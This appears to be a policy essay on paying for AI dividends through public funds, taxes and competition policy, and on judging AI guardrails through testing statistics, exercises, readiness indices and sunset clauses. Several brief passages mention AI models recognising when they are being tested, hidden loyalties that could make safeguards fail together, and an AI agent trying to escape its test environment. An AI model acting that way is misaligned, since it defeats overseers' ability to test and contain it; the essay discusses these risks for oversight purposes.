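A dividend of $1,000 a year for 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. If the fund paid out 4% a year, a rate that should let it keep its value after inflation, it would need $8.5 trillion.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that the tax would apply to leading AI firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue, and that companies with other businesses would have to split them off. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% payout to give everyone just over $1,000 a year.

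AI companies that spend their cash on data centres pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise most of that money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the public would give up shareholder votes in exchange for income. According to the press release, the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if their value falls. The Treasury would owe nothing, but the public's dividend would halve if share prices did.

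Altman has suggested a slower method, in which companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, contrasts this with OpenAI's April 2026 proposal, which calls for a Public Wealth Fund but doesn't specify how to fill it. If Altman's levy covered only the companies in Sanders's bill, worth $14 trillion by his figures, and the fund made no payouts, it would take about 37 years to reach $8.5 trillion with flat share prices. If prices rose by 10% a year, it would take about ten. Altman's version would cover other large companies too, so the fund could grow faster.

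President Trump has said he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, while Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion.

| Fund | Size | Per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
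|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $70 billion | $206 | $8 |
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| Needed for $1,000 each | $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| Needed for $12,000 each | $102 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Alaska's fund | $91.9 billion | $124,000 | $5,000 |
| Norway's fund | $2.1 trillion | $375,000 | $15,000 |

A national fund could therefore supplement wages within a decade or two, but it could not replace them unless AI made the companies it invests in many times more valuable.

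### Who would vote the shares

Sanders wants the fund to give the public control as well as income. A commission of seven would use the fund's votes to block corporate decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. That gives the opposition some say, but it also gives seven people half the votes in every leading AI company. A president who captured the commission could favour loyal companies or press them to build the hidden loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

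Ownership also gives the government a reason to go easy on the companies. If regulators blocked a dangerous model and share prices fell by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and every voter's dividend would shrink. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar objection to the stakes that the Trump administration has already taken in 41 companies. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, he compares the government to a referee who now has a stake in the teams.

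Those stakes also lack the protections that Alaska and Norway built. DeHaven says the administration bought them without approval from Congress. In Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow says the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. Its largest holding, in Intel, fell from a peak of $61 billion to about $41 billion within weeks. A better fund would hold non-voting shares across the whole economy and leave control of AI companies to regulators. OpenAI's proposal also favours diversified investments.

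### Incomes, taxes and competition

A guaranteed income is a regular payment to everyone from ordinary government revenue, so it can start before a fund has grown. At $12,000 a year it would cost the United States about $4.1 trillion, well over half of what the federal government spent in 2025. A legislature could repeal it, narrow who qualifies, or let inflation erode it. Social Security, the American state pension, has lasted since 1935, even though the Supreme Court held in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits. Politicians mostly leave the programme alone because pensioners vote, and a guaranteed income would probably also depend on pressure from voters.

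A tax on AI companies' profits would raise the most money when the companies are most profitable. But companies can report profits in low-tax countries, and governments compete to attract them. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, then in January 2026 exempted American companies from the main rules. Countries without leading AI companies are worse off, because they may lose income tax as jobs disappear and be unable to tax the American firms whose AI replaces the workers. Partly for this reason, Carvalho recommends that other democracies develop their own AI systems.

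Computing is harder to hide from tax authorities than profit. If ten million advanced chips ran all year, raising $340 billion from them would take a tax of about $3.90 per chip per hour, more than many customers paid to rent an Nvidia H100 in 2025. A tax that high would drive data centres abroad. A medical laboratory would also pay as much tax as an advertising company for the same computing power. A small computing tax might help to start a fund, but it could not sustain a large dividend.

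Carvalho would start with competition policy, which tries to stop wealth and power from concentrating before anyone has to redistribute them. American competition authorities now mostly ask whether a merger would raise prices or reduce quality for consumers. Carvalho wants to restore the older aim of preventing concentrated economic power. Senator John Sherman, whose 1890 act was the first federal antitrust law, argued that a country that would not endure a king should not endure "an autocrat of trade".

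This would need new measurements. Regulators commonly measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so four equal firms score 2,500, and a merger of two of them raises the score to 3,750. Regulators using that index would miss someone who controlled an AI developer, a power company and a robot maker without dominating any one market. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51% of a $100 billion company. The company then buys 51% of ten smaller ones, and each of those does the same with ten more. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a right to only about 30% of their profits. Carvalho proposes that regulators map such ownership networks before approving a merger.

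Merger control cannot stop a company from growing by building better models, and Carvalho doesn't want to punish success. Merger control also works against a fund to some extent, because strong competition lowers AI companies' profits and so the dividend, though it also makes AI cheaper for everyone. Cheap AI available from several suppliers probably does more for political order than a larger dividend from a monopoly.

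| Institution | Who controls it | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with a dividend | Trustees invest; the legislature usually sets the payment | Appoint loyal trustees, or spend the earnings on something else |
| Guaranteed income | The legislature, through a payments agency | Repeal it, restrict who qualifies, or let inflation erode it |
| Tax on AI profits or computing | The legislature and the tax authority | Exempt favoured companies, or cut enforcement |
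| Competition policy | Competition authorities and courts | Drop cases, or approve mergers that are hard to reverse |

### Whether the jobs will disappear

All this may be unnecessary if AI replaces workers slowly or creates new jobs for them. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages but not cause mass joblessness. Earlier waves of automation did not cause mass joblessness. Carvalho replies that those waves let people move from physical to mental work, and that people may have nowhere to move if AI does the mental work too.

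Early evidence of AI's effect on jobs and pay is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied American payroll records up to mid-2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. But Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours.

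These results are compatible, because firms can stop hiring beginners long before total employment falls. They also describe the labour market before the much more capable agents of 2026. Governments cannot easily track what has happened since. Nagar and Eaves cite a letter in which senators from both parties, including Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, asked for better federal data on AI's effect on work. Collecting this data would be cheap, and the government could use it in an if-then rule that raises contributions to a fund as labour's share of income falls.

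Uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs is a good argument against taking half of every AI company now, but a weaker one against starting a small fund. Alaska's fund began with a $734,000 deposit in 1977 and took almost half a century to reach its present size. A levy on profits would also adjust automatically, raising little if AI proved disappointing.

### Dependence, and why the powerful might agree

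People who live on a government payment may be afraid to oppose the government. Alaska already denies its dividend to residents who spent part of the previous year in prison for a felony. A harsher government could extend such a rule to people convicted of illegal protest. The danger is small when the payment is $1,000 and people have jobs, but it would be severe if the payment were their only income.

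One remedy is to give people assets instead of a promise of income. Gardels favours savings accounts for everyone, noting that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares. Courts usually protect property better than benefits. But people can sell their assets. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a few rich men ended up owning much of the country's industry. The accounts would therefore need to limit how much people could sell each year.

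In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. They recommend AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, along with institutions that are closer to ordinary people. This would preserve the bargaining power that a dividend cannot supply. But it may not last if full automation becomes cheaper, and that risk is a reason to build a fund alongside such technology.

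Carvalho raises the hardest objection, that elites who no longer need workers will see no point in a basic income. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for one could fall behind its rivals. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his bill. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence age* (2026) does propose a public fund, but it describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and a company can easily support a fund before anyone has said who will pay for it.

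However, AI companies still need things the public can refuse, such as sites for data centres, connections to the power grid and government contracts. Elites also compete with each other, and Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on a sympathetic faction of them. He would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, because randomly chosen people are less likely to have ties to AI companies. Some of the seats on a fund's board could be filled the same way.

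All of these sources of leverage would shrink if AI replaced most workers, which is the best reason to write the rules early. A constitutional clause would be the hardest to undo, but Alaska's experience suggests it should protect the dividend as well as the fund's principal. The clause could promise a fixed share of the fund's average value instead of a dollar amount, so that the dividend would fall in bad years without giving legislators a reason to abolish it.

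## How to judge whether a guardrail works

Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982, so we can see which parts of the arrangement lasted and which failed. Most guardrails against AI are at most a few years old, and some exist only as bills. The disasters they are meant to prevent are rare, so many years may pass without clear evidence of whether the guardrails work. A government can still judge them if it decides beforehand what to ask and what evidence to collect.

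### Six questions

| Criterion | Question | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Does it reduce the danger? | Results in exercises and real incidents, compared with having no such measure |
| Abuse | Can someone abuse it? | What the worst plausible officeholder could do with it, and who could stop them |
| Acceptance | Do people accept it? | Whether those who lose from a decision still obey it |
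| Cost | What does it cost? | Money, delayed products and lost privacy |
| Speed | Can it act in time? | Hours from the first warning to action, and how fast the danger spreads |
| Reversibility | Can people undo it? | Who can end it, how quickly, and what damage would remain |

A law that lets an agency suspend any company's AI models for 30 days might do well on speed but badly on abuse, since a minister could use it against a company whose owner funds the opposition. Requiring a judge's approval would make abuse harder but slow the agency down. Adding up six scores would hide trade-offs like this one. A measure that a ruler can use to stay in power is bad even if it is cheap, quick and popular.

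Opinion polls can overstate public acceptance of a guardrail, because people often support a power until someone uses it against their side. When Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election, even the pro-European finalist condemned the ruling.

How easy a guardrail should be to reverse depends on who wants to reverse it. Voters should be able to end the agency's power to suspend models, but a president should not be able to end a ban on using AI to detain legislators. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that governments classify their uses of AI partly by how reversible an error would be. Guardrails should likewise be judged by how large their mistakes would be and how easily they could be undone. For example, a company can survive a wrongful 30-day suspension more easily than a wrongful permanent ban.

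### Weighing one danger against another

Acemoglu and Robinson describe a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to control. A measure that moves a weak state into this corridor can push a strong one out of it, and a register of AI agents might do both. Judging such a measure against only one of these dangers therefore gives a one-sided answer.

Limits on government need the same treatment, since a rule that slows down repression can also slow the response to a real attack.

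The following figures are invented to illustrate how to judge a law that gives the state power to suspend AI models. Without the law, there is a 2% chance over ten years that a company's owners seize power and a 1% chance that the state seriously abuses its own power. The law cuts the chance of a private seizure to 1% but raises the chance of state abuse to 1.5%, so the combined risk falls from 3% to 2.5%. If the chance of state abuse rises to 2.5% instead, the combined risk is 3.5% and the law does net harm.

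This treats the two disasters as equally bad, which they may not be. A state with an army and a police force might hold on to power for decades, while a court might remove a company's owners within a year. Or the company's owners might be harder to remove, because nobody votes on them. The last three columns of the table weight the chance of each disaster by its severity, and a lower total is better.

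| | Private seizure | State abuse | Total if equally bad | Total if state abuse is three times as bad | Total if private seizure is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 2% | 1% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Law, with a small rise in abuse | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Law, with a large rise in abuse | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Either result can reverse if state abuse and a private seizure are not equally bad. The law that increases abuse slightly becomes harmful if state abuse is more than twice as bad as a private seizure. The law that increases it greatly becomes worthwhile if a private seizure is more than one and a half times as bad as state abuse.

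Nobody can measure these chances to within half a percentage point. The argument that a 5% chance of success justifies almost any spending has the same weakness. The calculation still helps people find out what they disagree about. Two legislators who agree on the chances of a private seizure and of state abuse may disagree only about how long a government would keep the power it had abused, and they can look for evidence on that. A fuller calculation would include the chance that the state becomes too weak to govern.

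### Why a clean record proves little

The obvious way to check a safeguard is to count its failures. Suppose testers give a government AI system 300 unlawful orders and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A system that obeys one unlawful order in 100 still has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

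If a guardrail never fails in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The real rate may be far lower than this ceiling, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But a 1% failure rate would be dangerous in a ministry. A leader who tried 100 differently worded orders would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one obeyed, if each attempt were independent. To bring the ceiling down to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

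*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed their patients. Tests of AI have a further problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common. Even 30,000 tests that find no harm might reveal little about such a model.

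The formula fits political crises even less well, because they are few and no two are alike. They also influence each other, since a president who sees a neighbouring leader defy a court and get away with it may try the same. If many ministries use one model, a hidden loyalty in that model could make all their safeguards fail at once. Plotters also choose the moment when the safeguards look weakest, so quiet years are not a random sample of the conditions a guardrail has to withstand.

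Even if crises were independent of one another, there would be too few to show whether a guardrail works. To detect a fall in a country's risk of crisis from 2% to 1% per decade by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 country-decades with the guardrail and as many without it. Collecting that much data from the 193 countries in the United Nations would take about 240 years.

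### Exercises, comparisons and incident records

A government can learn more about whether a guardrail works by staging a crisis than by waiting for one. In an exercise, officials, judges and an AI developer might respond to a simulated order to lock legislators out of parliament. Observers would record how long it took anyone to notice, who refused, and whether a judge's ruling reached the people operating the AI system. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran a similar exercise for disease outbreaks, Polaris II, to test how information and staff moved between countries.

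Exercises are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving strength, because the participants know that nobody is really seizing power. They help only if someone acts on the results. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge, and officials had fixed little of this by the time COVID-19 arrived.

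Computer simulations can explore how companies might respond to a rule. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends using them to find unintended consequences but does not expect them to predict the future. A simulation might show, for example, that developers would split one large model into several smaller ones to stay below a threshold.

Comparing jurisdictions works best when similar places adopt a measure at different times and its effects stay local. For example, researchers could compare how well voters know their polling places in regions where officials test chatbots and in regions where they don't. They could learn much less about frontier safety by comparing California with Nevada, because people in both states use the same models and California's law changes how developers build them.

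A comparison also requires knowing which rules each place lacks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a separate code for rules that researchers looked for and did not find, to distinguish them from rules they have not yet looked for. Without that distinction, the countries with the best-documented laws would appear to have the most rules.

Incident records come closest to direct evidence of harm, but raw counts can mislead. Media reports of AI incidents have risen since 2020, according to the OECD's monitor. The rise could reflect more dangerous AI, more people using it, or more journalists writing about it. Xavier treats such reports as an early warning and an incomplete measure of harm. A law that requires reporting will also raise the count in its first year, even if it makes AI safer.

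An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which no one reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is at least rare. If only 10% answered, it might be common. A regulator that receives no incident reports therefore needs to know how many companies would have reported an incident, and how many models and agents they were running.

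### What 22 European experts worried about

Experts can judge dangers that have not happened yet, but a survey measures their opinions, which depend on whom the researchers ask and how. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements over policy. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. In the first round, 55% of respondents picked concentration of power as one of the most prominent risks to democratic societies, a larger share than for any other risk.

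That 55% is 12 of 22 respondents, each of whom could choose up to three risks. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of experts, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to three-quarters. They were not, since about nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and only two respondents came from industry.

The survey's wording matters more for political order, because the option was "Concentration of power to AI companies". The result therefore does not show how many experts feared concentration of power in the state. The option closest to that fear, privacy and surveillance, got five votes. Although the survey is reasonable evidence that this group worried about companies in 2024, it does not support the claim that companies are more dangerous than governments.

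The answers about what makes a law last are more useful. In the second round, 84% of respondents rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important for keeping the EU's AI Act up to date, the highest score of any option. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last. Ojanen and colleagues also found that the panel thought the policies it most wanted, such as global governance of AI, were among the least likely. Anyone assessing a proposed guardrail should therefore ask how likely a legislature is to fund it, as well as how well it would work.

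Surveys would be more informative if they asked for forecasts that can later be checked. Each year, a panel of experts could estimate the chance that, in the next 12 months, a government agency will disobey a court order about its use of AI. After several years, anyone could see which experts had been most accurate and give their views more weight.

### Language models and the narrow corridor

Democracy indices rate countries every year, so they could in principle show whether a guardrail kept a country in the corridor. V-Dem, one of the largest, combines many experts' judgments about each country, but bad news can sway experts. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng reported that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little evidence of the worldwide democratic decline that expert ratings suggest. An index may also register a loss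 of liberty only after it has happened.

In July 2026, Songhori tried a cheaper approach, using four language models to place twelve countries on Acemoglu and Robinson's chart. For each period, usually a decade, a model first listed the main events and trends, then scored the power of society and of the state from 0 to 10. Songhori gave the model its earlier scores each time to keep the country's path consistent. This took about 1,600 requests and cost roughly $15.

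The models placed most countries where the book does. Britain stayed inside the corridor, China left it after 1949, and Chile left in 1973 and later returned. The models also placed Zambia inside the corridor, although Songhori had expected it to be a weak state that exists mainly on paper.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the models were very probably trained on both the book and V-Dem's data. One model's list of events in Britain between 1829 and 1838 included a comment that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of life in the corridor. Songhori accepts that agreement with V-Dem shows consistency with expert opinion but cannot establish accuracy. Even that consistency is limited. The levels of China's society score had a correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's, but for most countries, changes in state power from one period to the next were almost unrelated to changes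 in V-Dem's measure. That is partly because the V-Dem measure covers control of territory, which barely changes in an established state.

The four models agreed fairly well on when each country moved, but hardly at all on changes in India's state power. Translating the prompts into five other languages made little difference. But models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake. In the paper's account, Congo's state power rises under Mobutu and then collapses around independence in 1960, although Mobutu did not take full power until 1965.

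A more basic problem with using the method to judge guardrails is that one score per decade is too coarse to show the effect of a law passed last year, and the chart has no axis for the power of companies. The models' disagreements may be the most useful output, since historians can use them to decide which cases to examine first. A fairer test would use invented countries, whose histories no model could have read.

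### Counting institutions

The most ambitious attempt to measure readiness is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They checked public evidence from 24 countries against 130 yes-or-no indicators, grouped the indicators into 22 subjects, and gave each country one of five grades on each subject.

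Sixteen of the 24 countries got one of the top two grades for setting AI standards, but only six did for reporting incidents and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. Governments seem to write standards more readily than they build ways to enforce them, which fits what the Delphi panel said about enforcement.

The World Internet Conference grades carefully. It publishes its grading rules, gives no overall score or ranking, and warns that a "no" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Many of the top grades also require a record of action, so passing a law is not enough to earn them.

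But the indicators mostly don't measure why a government acted. A country can reach the top two grades for deployment control only if officials have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government could therefore qualify by banning a chatbot for criticising its leader, but not by having rules that prevented every serious problem. The assessment scores media oversight mainly by whether the public has channels for complaints, so a country with no free press could get full marks. It also leaves out military AI, which a leader planning a coup would want most.

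Counting institutions does not measure how well they protect political order. One indicator is whether a country has set up a national AI safety institute or a similar body. The United States has one, but a director still lost the job after four days. An office can exist without money, independence or anyone willing to use its powers. It can also work very well for the wrong purpose, as an efficient register does when a secret police force uses it.

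Companies also adapt to whatever inspectors count. Paz argues that compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible, for example from a regulated company to an unregulated supplier. Paz offers no new data, but the same thing happens in tax avoidance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes an "effectiveness" score, but states that the score covers design and readiness and is not evidence that a policy caused any outcome.

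Public health has already tested a readiness index in a real crisis. The Global Health Security Index was published in October 2019, just before COVID-19, and ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5 out of 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries' scores were not correlated with how quickly they detected the virus or how many people died. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that Jamaica and Fiji, which ranked among the least prepared countries, had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies found that the index failed this test.

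Whether a guardrail seems to work may depend on when researchers check. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores on the index had more deaths per person. The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths per person. Wealth may explain both the scores and the later death rates, so the reversal does not show that the index works, but it does show that an early review can reject a measure that later looks useful. No one has tested AI readiness indices in a comparable way.

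### Reviews with a deadline

A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a power by making it lapse unless they renew it. The clause works best when the main danger is that officials will abuse the power. It works badly for limits on the government, since a ruler could escape them by blocking renewal. The three-year expiry in the June federal draft had a similar flaw, because the audits of AI developers would have ended if Congress had deadlocked over renewal.

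A deadline doesn't guarantee a real review. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. The FBI improperly searched the resulting database. The law was due to expire in April 2026. Congress postponed the date by 10 days and then by another 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, while the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. The law lapsed in June.

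Even then, the surveillance could continue. In March, a court had approved the programme for another year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that agencies may keep operating under such orders until they expire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that phone and internet companies might still refuse to cooperate, arguing that nobody could compel them. EPIC, which campaigns for tighter privacy rules, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform bills from both parties. The deadline gave critics bargaining power, but it did not settle the reforms or cleanly end the programme.

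A better sunset clause would require an independent evaluation six months before the vote and guarantee a vote on amendments. It would also state when orders already in force must end. Xavier suggests reviewing AI rules every three or six months, which would let officials correct small problems long before the legislature's deadline.

### What to record from the start

Whoever runs a guardrail should keep records from the start, because reviewers can't reconstruct them later. In the hypothetical case of a power to suspend AI models, the agency should first record how often dangerous incidents happened before the law took effect. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether ten incidents a year is an improvement.

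The agency should log every request to suspend a model, including those it refuses. Each entry should give the official who made the request, the evidence, the company affected, how many hours the decision took, and the result of any appeal. If the agency refused nine requests against companies that supported the government and granted nine against companies that did not, a reviewer would see the pattern only in the full list. The agency should also record near misses, such as an AI agent's failed attempt to escape its test environment, because they are far more common than disasters.

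Every test result needs a date, the model's version and a description of its safeguards. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) stresses that evidence about AI goes out of date as systems change, so a test from March may be a poor guide to the model in use by September. Reviewers should publish the evidence behind each judgment, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) does for its ratings of AI governance, so that critics can challenge specific claims about an institution. The opposition and the courts also need access to the secret evidence, so that the government is not the only judge of its own conduct.

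Before the law takes effect, the legislature should also write down what result would count as failure. Otherwise supporters can call three quiet years a success and treat three bad years as proof that the agency needs more power.
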